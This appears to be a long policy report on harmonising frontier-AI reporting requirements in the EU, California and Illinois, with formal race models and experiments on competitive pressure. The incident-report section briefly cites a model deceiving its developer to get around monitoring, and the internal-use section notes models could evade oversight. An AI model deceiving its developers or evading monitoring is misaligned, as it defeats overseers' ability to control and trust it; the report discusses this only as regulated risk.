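# Harmonising AI reporting requirements across major economies, and whether shared expectations reduce competitive pressure

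## What AI developers report, and what harmonising the rules is meant to achieve

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A reporting requirement is a rule or formal expectation that such a company disclose how it handles severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack unsupervised or escapes its developer's control. Several governments have imposed these requirements since 2025. The European Union has them under its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. Voluntary schemes, such as the commitments that AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, partly overlap with these requirements.

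Legislators usually decide which companies the rules cover by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). California and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and place the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU sets its computation threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

Harmonisation means making the requirements of different jurisdictions match in scope, content, timing or format. Its advocates expect it to cut paperwork. Many also expect it to weaken competitive pressure, the incentive to spend less on safety or disclosure because a rival might gain by doing so. This second aim is more ambitious and depends on much more than making the forms match.

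### The five reports

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers all five kinds of report.

A safety framework is a standing document in which a developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them. It covers, for instance, which capabilities would count as dangerous, which safeguards would follow, and how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Illinois and California require large developers to publish the framework on their websites, but allow them to redact trade secrets and security details. In the EU, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's safety duties. Companies that sign it give the unredacted framework to the AI Office, a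 part of the European Commission, and publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

A model report covers a single model and comes out around its release. The two US states require every frontier developer to publish basic facts about the model. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside testing. The EU version goes to the AI Office and is much more detailed. It includes the company's argument for why the risks are acceptable, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves.

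Developers file an incident report when something has gone wrong. The EU term is "serious incident" and the US state term is "critical safety incident"; this report uses "reportable incident" for both. One example from the state laws is a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The reports go to the AI Office in the EU, the Office of Emergency Services in California, and the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Both states exempt them from public-records law, so the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries.

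Developers also use their strongest models internally, sometimes well before releasing them to customers, and a model could evade oversight during that use too. Large developers in California and Illinois therefore send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

The fifth report is an audit result, which only the Illinois law requires among these laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer then publishes the auditor's report with redactions. An audit is a form of verification, in which someone other than the reporting party checks that a report is true and complete.

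*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, says officials need the information developers report when they buy AI systems, design policy, and decide where to assign limited enforcement staff. Incident reports can also protect other companies by warning them of flaws their models may share. For example, a prompt that defeats the safeguards of one company's model often works on another's.

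The leading AI companies already publish frameworks, but California's legislators made reporting compulsory in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), their 2025 law. They wrote in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that not every developer was reporting consistently or sufficiently. An earlier bill analysis from the California State Assembly quoted a blunter explanation from a June 2024 open letter, in which current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks.

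### Degrees of harmonisation

Rules can match to different degrees, the loosest being a shared vocabulary. California and Illinois use the same threshold for catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The EU's concept is broader and includes violations of rights and damage to the environment, so reports on "severe risk" from the US and the EU may not cover the same things.

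A common template goes further and sets the document's format. The EU has a Model Documentation Form for the AI Act's general transparency duties. A guide from the law firm Sidley, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as an easy way for companies to record what the Act requires. Cross-border templates are rarer. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight policy frameworks in 2024 and found that most had little detail on the content or format of each document. The EU code has since supplied much of that detail, but only for Europe.

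A common minimum is a set of requirements that every participating jurisdiction imposes and may exceed. US states have developed something like this without a treaty. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois modelled its law largely on those of California and New York, then added the compulsory audit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four measures that recur in US and international schemes: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

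Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts a report made under another's rules. Illinois already has a one-way version. A developer that meets a federal rule the state has designated as equivalent counts as complying with the matching Illinois duties, and if it then breaks the federal rule, it also breaks Illinois law. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* proposed a far wider arrangement in August 2025, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds objected in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the EU code mostly informs regulators while SB 53 informs the public, so Californians would lose the published documents. The objection is fair, and it applies to any recognition scheme in which the two jurisdictions' reports go to different readers.

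Harmonisation is closest when the rules are identical. California and Illinois, for example, require a safety framework to cover the same ten topics, described in almost the same words.

However, similar wording in two states' rules is a poor guide to how much work a company saves. States with identical rules can still each require their own filing, with different deadlines and offices. Mutual recognition can spare a company the second filing even where the texts differ.

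### Three claims about what harmonisation does

The case for harmonising is usually presented as one argument made up of three claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false. Each claim depends on some version of the same four conditions: the rules must cover the companies or countries that matter, the reports must contain information that readers can compare, that information must be true, and there must be consequences when a report is bad, false or missing.

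The cost claim is that complying with one set of duties costs a company less than complying with several. Bommasani and colleagues accept it, and call harmonisation between jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers. The regimes must cover the same company, since a developer active in a single jurisdiction saves nothing. The content they require must be similar enough for one document to satisfy both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a specimen from an AI evaluation group, draws on both the EU code and SB 53, so a single text for two regimes is at least feasible. Truthfulness matters because a regulator who doubts the checking done abroad will ask for more. The document must also have legal consequences in the second jurisdiction, where the authority must accept it as compliance and not open its own inquiry into the same points. Even if all these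 conditions are met, the savings are in money and staff time, and they improve safety only if the company spends them on it.

Companies claim that a developer discloses and takes precautions more readily when its rivals must do so too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 for this reason, arguing that without it companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, likewise spoke of a "level playing field" in a California State Senate press release. Anthropic is an interested party, since a company that already makes such disclosures loses little when the law requires its competitors to do the same.

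A law can make developers disclose more without making them more cautious. Suppose two developers are each considering an extra month of testing before a release. A law that makes both publish their test results removes the disadvantage of being the only one to admit to a problem, but the extra month still means a month of lost sales. To change the testing as well, the law has to bind every rival that could take those sales, because a single serious competitor outside the rules (a coverage gap) restores the incentive to release sooner. The published results must also be comparable and honest, and somebody must treat careful companies better than careless ones.

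The same reasoning underlies the claim that governments regulate more readily when other governments do. The CSIS paper describes governments as weighing the protection of citizens against economic and technological competition with other countries, and a government that expects its rivals to regulate has less to fear from that competition. OpenAI, quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern AI*, has argued for a domestic version it calls "reverse federalism", in which US states pass compatible rules that become the foundation of a national standard.

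Illinois's borrowing from California is only weak support for the government claim, because copying another state's statute takes little effort and Illinois does not fear that California will overtake it in military technology. Harmonising rules between rivals is a different problem from harmonising them between allies. Between rivals, coverage means including the countries with competing developers, above all the United States and China. Comparable content means that each government can tell whether the other's rules are as strict as its own. Truthfulness extends to whether the other government enforces its law, and a government that quietly stops enforcing must stand to lose something. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws partly in the name of winning a race against China, and shared rules would have to overcome the fear of losing that race for the government claim to hold.

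### Duties to disclose and duties to be safe

A company can be required to disclose what it does without being required to take or avoid any particular action for safety. In their analysis of SB 53, California State Assembly staff wrote that the bill sets no particular standards and that developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The legislature also found that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care, which is different from transparency.

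The distinction between reporting rules and safety rules is less clear in practice. California also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, and forbids false statements about that compliance. But the developer writes the framework itself and may change it, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code accept a stronger duty. They may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, and must otherwise restrict, withhold or withdraw it. Even so, each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office. Neither arrangement amounts to a full safety floor, meaning a minimum level of precaution that every competitor must maintain.

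Disclosure might still improve safety indirectly. Buyers, including governments, which buy on a large scale, could prefer the better-documented model. Investors who read that a developer's safeguards are thin may expect lawsuits or a forced withdrawal, and demand a higher return. The route through the courts is more developed. When a company injures someone, a judge asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and published safety plans help answer that. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic made this argument about an earlier California bill, which was vetoed. Bommasani and colleagues likewise expect lawsuits to fall hardest on developers with suspect practices. But their history of the tobacco industry suggests that lawsuits can take decades to have this effect. Strong evidence linking smoking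 to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the major legal settlement came in 1998.

Regulators can respond to companies' reports by enforcing existing law or writing new rules. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand information and access to models and to order recalls. Finally, reporting can affect companies through their rivals. Bommasani and colleagues predict a "race to the top" once companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, because any shortfall would be visible. But a cautious company may also discover that its competitors do less than it had assumed, and relax its own measures.

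Which of these routes is available depends on who receives the report. A published framework can influence buyers, investors, courts and rivals. A confidential summary of internal-use risks goes to a state office that must restrict access to it, so mostly only the regulator can respond. Some scholars call the whole approach "transparency washing", in which pursuing disclosure replaces substantive change. Bommasani and colleagues respond that governments need a concrete plan for using the information they collect.

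### What each kind of evidence can show

No single body of evidence is enough to test all three claims. Formal models of technology races can show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance whether knowing a rival's progress makes a company more or less careful, but not whether real companies fit those assumptions. In experiments, researchers put people into such a race and change one rule at a time. This gives good evidence of cause and effect, but the stakes are far lower than for a company with billions invested.

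The texts of the laws are the best source on coverage and comparable content, but they do not show whether anyone complies. The AI incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of that, since they show who reported what, to whom and how fast. However, the cases are few, and nobody can observe the same incident under a different law. Compliance budgets and estimates are directly relevant to the claim about costs, but many come from companies with an interest in the answer.

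Company conduct is the most direct evidence on the company claim, because it shows whether developers loosen their commitments when a competitor is not bound. Their motives are hard to isolate, though, because a company that drops a pledge may blame competition for a decision it wanted to make anyway. On the government claim, AI declarations show what states will sign, and older treaties with reporting duties show whether states keep reporting afterwards, including to adversaries. Tax, accounting, pollution and banking have the longest records, with measurements from before and after shared reporting rules took effect. These records come closest to showing how disclosure affects behaviour, but regulators understood the products and risks of those industries far better than anyone yet understands frontier AI.

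## What formal models of technology races say about shared information and shared rules

In a formal model of a technology race, a few competitors each choose how much care to take, and the modeller works out which choices none of them would want to change, given what the others choose. These models bear on two questions about reporting requirements: whether competitors take more care when they know more about each other, and how much more a rule achieves when it binds all of them rather than only some.

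### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

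A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. That gain outweighs any difference in ability when µ is 0.5, but it rarely decides the race when µ is 10.

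The modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so its expected payoff rises by εse/µ. But its AI is also riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en).

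If each team knows only its own capability x, a strong team expects to win and can take precautions, while a weak team takes more risks. The same trade-off gives s = x/(en − e + 1).

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e.

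Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster. The table shows the formulas for low µ and two worked cases with two teams.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Disaster risk at low µ | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 50% | 0% |
| Their own only | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(ne − e + 1)) | 78% | 33% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 67% | 42% |

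In the first case, the risk is 1 − (2 × 0.5)/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent, with private information and 1 − 0.5/(0.5 × 3), or 67 percent, with public information. The second case needs different formulas because some teams reach complete safety and cannot go higher. The risk with no information is zero once µ reaches en. The risk with private information is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ), which here is 4/12, or 33 percent. The risk with public information is (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ/(e(n + 1)) + 1, which here is 1/12 − 2/3 + 1, or 42 percent.

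So publishing capabilities makes the race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second. With private information, a reckless team wins only if every team is weak, since a strong team would have taken care and still won. That becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, a reckless team can win whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which stays fairly common.

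Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result as a warning that information increases the danger, and having no information is always the safest case in their model. But AI companies already know a good deal about their own systems, and no reporting law could change that. The useful comparison is therefore between private and public knowledge, and the model does not show that either is safer in general.

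In one model, extra teams always add risk when capabilities are public or wholly unknown. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way, finding that splitting an industry into more firms moves its resources from safety to speed. But competition can also slow some firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), some firms delay their release to learn from rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves.

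### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth a large sacrifice of safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is here the usual mathematical constant and m is called the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model, where the highest score always wins.

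When states publish their capabilities, some learn that they are far apart and compete less hard, while others learn that they are close and cut corners on safety. Luck weakens the second effect most, because a small sacrifice of safety no longer makes winning nearly certain. It reduces the danger less when capabilities are private, because much of that danger comes from weak states gambling for fear that they are behind. Public information is therefore less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the main simulation, which assumes high enmity, public information becomes the riskier of the two above about m = 6.

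The paper illustrates private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built fast in response, and by 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of Sputnik illustrates the opposite case, because the Soviet lead was public. That lead was also small, and the United States had its own satellite in orbit four months later. Both episodes fit the theory well, but they were chosen to illustrate it and do not test it.

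Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low for novel technologies and high when a new product is an iteration of an existing one. Most new frontier AI models improve on the previous one by known methods, which suggests that the race to build them has become more decisive. If so, the case for publishing capabilities is weaker than Emery-Xu and colleagues' general result implies. In a summary for a non-technical audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single formal model, including their own.

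### Reports about safety and a safety floor

Both race models vary what competitors know about each other's capability, but most reporting duties cover the precautions a developer takes and what happens when those precautions fail. A safety framework reveals little to rivals about who is ahead. Reports on individual AI models are a partial exception, since the results of dangerous-capability tests also show how capable a model is. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the "information hazard" in the race models as an argument against publishing safety frameworks, or the benefits of open capabilities as an argument for it.

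Adding a safety floor of 0.8 to Armstrong and colleagues' no-information model, with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, shows the effect that knowledge of safety practice can have. This calculation was made for this report and does not appear in their paper.

Without a floor, each team chooses s = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent. If a floor of 0.8 binds both teams, each stays at 0.8 because it would like to go lower but cannot, and the risk is 20 percent.

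Now let the floor bind only one team, and let the other know it. If the free team chooses s, it has a head start of 0.8 − s. It loses only if its rival's capability exceeds its own by more than that, which happens with probability (1 − (0.8 − s))²/2, or (0.2 + s)²/2. Since e = 1, the free team gets nothing when its rival wins, so it maximises

s × [1 − (0.2 + s)²/2].

The maximum is at s ≈ 0.69, where 1 − (0.2 + s)²/2 − s(0.2 + s) = 0. The free team then wins about 61 percent of the time, and the risk is 0.61 × 0.31 + 0.39 × 0.20, or about 27 percent.

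If the free team instead does not know about the floor and expects a normal race, it stays at 0.5 and wins about 75 percent of the time, and the risk is about 43 percent.

| Who must keep s = 0.8 | Safety levels | Disaster risk | Payoff to a bound team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 (no team bound) |
| One team, and its rival does not know | 0.8 and 0.5 | 43% | 0.20 |
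| One team, and its rival knows | 0.8 and 0.69 | 27% | 0.31 |
| Both teams | 0.8 and 0.8 | 20% | 0.40 |

If a team's rival can see that it is holding back, both safety and the careful team benefit, because a rival that knows it faces a slower competitor has less need to cut corners. Restraint that the rival cannot see achieves little and leaves the careful team worse off. This gives some formal support to the claim that companies take more care when they can see that others do.

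This support holds only if the careful team is bound to its commitment. Once the free team has settled at 0.69, the careful team would do best to drop from 0.8 to about 0.61 if nothing prevented it. A rival that understands this has no reason to believe a mere announcement. A report lowers the risk when it describes a commitment that the company cannot quietly abandon. California's requirement that developers follow their own published frameworks creates such a commitment, but a weak one, because developers may rewrite the frameworks.

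The free team also earns slightly more outside the floor (0.42) than under it (0.40), so it has a small incentive to stay outside. These percentages are not estimates for real companies. The calculation assumes that teams are equally matched and that everyone can measure safety as a single number, neither of which is true of frontier AI.

### When a credible report is enough

Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which of two simple games the competitors are playing. In both, developers A and B each choose to be careful or to rush. Each cell gives A's payoff first and then B's, and the basic logic depends only on how the payoffs rank.

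In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing pays whatever the rival does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Both therefore rush and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both were careful.

In an assurance game, each developer wants to be careful so long as the other is:

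| Assurance game | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, mutual care and mutual rushing are both stable, and which one results depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from care and 3p + 2(1 − p) from rushing. Care is better for A when p is above one half.

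A credible report that B is being careful can therefore be enough to change A's behaviour in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same report doesn't change A's behaviour, and may even reassure A that rushing will earn it the full 4. A rule can change the outcome there only if it penalises rushing by more than 1. Reporting can still help by making violations easier to catch. If the authorities detect only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 2.

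*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and four of them correspond to cells in these tables. "Shared upside" is a high payoff when both are careful, and "shared downside" is a low one when both rush. "Low exposure" means that a careful company loses little if its rival rushes, and "low advantage" means that a company gains little by rushing against a careful rival. The fifth condition, "high trust", is the probability p. Reporting mainly affects trust and has little effect on the other four conditions unless somebody rewards or punishes companies for what they report. Lower exposure reduces the trust a company needs, though. If the payoff from being careful alone in the assurance game were 1.5 instead of 1, A would need to be only one-third sure that B would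 be careful.

The models so far assume that companies calculate their best choice, whereas evolutionary game theory assumes that they copy whatever has worked for others. If companies in a large industry repeatedly meet in pairs to play the assurance game above, care spreads when more than half of them are already careful and dies out when fewer are. Early rules could therefore matter a great deal, because they may decide whether an industry starts above that threshold. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) likewise expect small changes in incentives or regulation to have large effects that depend on earlier events. Their paper is a research agenda, so they have yet to establish this for AI companies.

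Han has also worked on a more detailed race game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces. Companies choose safe or unsafe development in each of many rounds while competing for a final prize. Unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does. Its only drawback is that each unsafe round adds to the company's own risk of a later accident. The company bears that risk alone, unlike the shared disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so it has a selfish reason to be careful even without a rule. Researchers have since run the game with human players.

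### Which game is it?

Writers disagree about which payoff table fits AI, as shown by the titles *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* and RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Several recent models suggest that the best fit depends on the level of danger.

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good. Each improvement raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, so each needs assurance that the other will.

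In one example, the turning point has a simple formula. Let β be the growth in profit that a firm gets from its own progress, and let γ measure how strongly its market share depends on being ahead. If the firms observe each other perfectly, they stop at the latest when the rate of disaster reaches β + γ/2. With β = 0.3, this limit is 0.3 if there is no rivalry over market share (γ = 0) and 0.8 if γ = 1, so rivalry can lead the firms to develop a much more dangerous technology even under full transparency.

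At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." His answer fits an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would want to carry on while the others paused. It is weak evidence, because it didn't commit him to anything and the condition is unlikely to be met soon.

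*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states' choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. The key quantity is C, the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. When C is low and the states are evenly matched, both race. This region, called "Preemption", includes the prisoner's dilemma. When C is higher, the states enter "Trust", an assurance game. When it is higher still, both pause without needing assurance. In a fourth region, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

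A simplified example shows when a state might keep to a mutual pause rather than race. Two equal states each value winning at 1, the other's victory at zero and a catastrophe at −C. Racing against a paused rival guarantees arriving first but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. A mutual pause gives each state an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5. A state therefore prefers to keep the pause if C exceeds about 2.3, meaning that it regards a catastrophe as more than twice as bad as winning is good.

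Such a calculation depends on how large governments believe the danger to be, so reporting could also help by changing that belief. Incident reports and published risk tests might persuade a government that the danger is larger than it thought, and so move it from a game in which reassurance is useless to one in which it works. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, citing polls and open letters, but they concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

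### Delay, secrecy and who reads the report

Even in an assurance game, reports have to arrive in time. If firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model notice only after a long delay that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses too much. Racing forever is then a stable outcome, and disaster is certain. Faster detection solves this when the firms trust each other to be rational. When each suspects that its rival may never stop, a moderate improvement in transparency can delay stopping, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait. Only much faster detection restores an early stop.

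Their second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and risk appears when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Firms can "pace" by moving only as fast as safety research does, each ready to race if the other does. Only racing is stable when risk is low, and only pacing when risk is high. In between, either is possible, but pacing survives only if firms keep their newest models hidden for a short enough time, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead during that time before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

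The confidential summaries of internal-use risk in California and Illinois come close to this idea, but rivals never see them and so cannot use them to confirm that nobody is secretly racing. State officials could reassure rivals indirectly by checking the summaries and announcing whether developers were keeping to an agreed pace, but there is currently no such pace.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a drawback of publishing safety warnings. Suppose a company finds that its model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to discover serious software flaws. A public warning lets defenders prepare. But a rival may also take it as a sign that the company is well ahead, since advanced models produce such findings more often, and speed up in response.

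In Ding's worked example, 70 percent of companies with such a finding are advanced, and a rival gains by accelerating if it believes there is at least a 60 percent chance that the company issuing a warning is advanced. When warnings are voluntary, only 18 percent of advanced companies report, compared with 28 percent of the others, because advanced companies have more to lose. The chance that a company issuing a warning is advanced therefore falls to exactly 60 percent, and the rival accelerates after about 61 percent of warnings. If the law made every company publish, that chance would rise to 70 percent and the rival would always accelerate. Each warning would then add four percentage points of accident risk through acceleration and remove three through better defences.

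Adding a confidential channel to defenders makes the overall reduction in accident risk more than six times larger. Advanced companies can report without alerting the rival, which accelerates after only 8 percent of the remaining public warnings. These figures come from invented inputs, and the result reverses if a company's lead is so large that rivals give up on hearing of it. Still, the example is a reason to send evidence of dangerous capabilities to officials and defenders first, while publishing the safety commitments that rivals need to see. The EU code's full model reports go to the AI Office, which is closer to this kind of confidential reporting than compulsory publication of test results would be.

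### Rules about safety and rules about speed

A shared rule can bind every company without limiting the activity that creates most of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Each gains by arriving first but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. When the model starts from a pessimistic published scenario, the racing companies pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

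Requiring every company to devote at least a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, does much less, lowering the risk only to about 54 percent. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, it can lower risk through extra safety effort, but it does not slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

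Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. In the safety-floor calculation above, restraint by one side still preserves more than three-quarters of the benefit. The results differ because that calculation assumes a single rival and lets each side choose only its level of safety, and Gan stresses that the response of rivals depends on how the prize works. The one-sided result should therefore not reassure anyone about a large coverage gap.

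In Gan's model, one kind of disclosure does slow the race to the coordinated pace. Every company publishes all its capability findings at once, so none can get ahead. This goes far beyond telling rivals how strong a model is, because it gives them the means to match it. No reporting law requires anything similar, and Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

### When regulators choose to harmonise

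Governments face a similar problem when they set rules. The best-developed theory comes from banking. In *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006), each national regulator cares about the stability of its banking system and the profits of its own banks. A laxer standard lets a country's banks operate more cheaply and win business abroad, while other countries bear some of the harm. Regulators acting separately therefore choose standards that are too low for all of them.

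They can escape the undercutting by handing the decision to a common regulator, but a single standard will suit some countries badly. A country joins when it gains more from ending the undercutting than it loses by giving up its own standard. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the gain rises as the countries' markets become more integrated and the loss shrinks as the countries become more alike.

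By this logic, harmonised AI rules should come most easily to allies with similar legal systems and shared markets. The United States and China differ far more in what they would want from a common standard. Their AI markets are also partly closed to each other, which reduces the gain in the banking model. But a catastrophe caused by AI would cross borders whether or not the markets were connected, so the banking model probably understates how much rivals would gain from a common rule. A common minimum that each government may exceed would also leave them more flexibility than the identical standard in the model.

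Undercutting is not inevitable. Governments can gain from it when a company's home country determines which rules apply, as under the older bank rules. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever the company is based, so relaxing it would help American developers there as much as European ones. In *Regulatory Competition in Capital Standards with Selection Effects among Banks*, governments that care equally about bank profits, taxpayers and consumers set higher standards alone than they would agree on together, because a strict standard improves the quality of a country's own banks but shifts risks to taxpayers abroad and reduces the total supply of credit. Whether harmonising AI rules would raise or lower them thus depends partly on what each government would have done alone. A common rule set at the level of the most reluctant participant could leave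 the strictest jurisdictions with less protection than they have now.

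## Experiments on racing, pledges and independent checking

No known experiment has tested harmonised reporting directly, for instance by giving some competitors a shared reporting rule and others different rules or none. The closest evidence comes from an AI race game played for small sums of money, experiments on climate pledges, and a field trial with pollution auditors in India.

### An AI race with human players

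Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the race game from the evolutionary models on people. They recruited 471 participants online, 338 of whom entered the main analysis. Each participant played a company in a race against one other, and in every round both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid a few points, shown here for A first and then B:

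| Points per round | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Unsafe choices could harm a player only at the end of the race, when the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

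These rules give each player a strong incentive to get slightly ahead. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 points, at a risk of no more than 10 percent. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, they tie again, and when the maximum risk is 90 percent, each can expect only 6.8 points.

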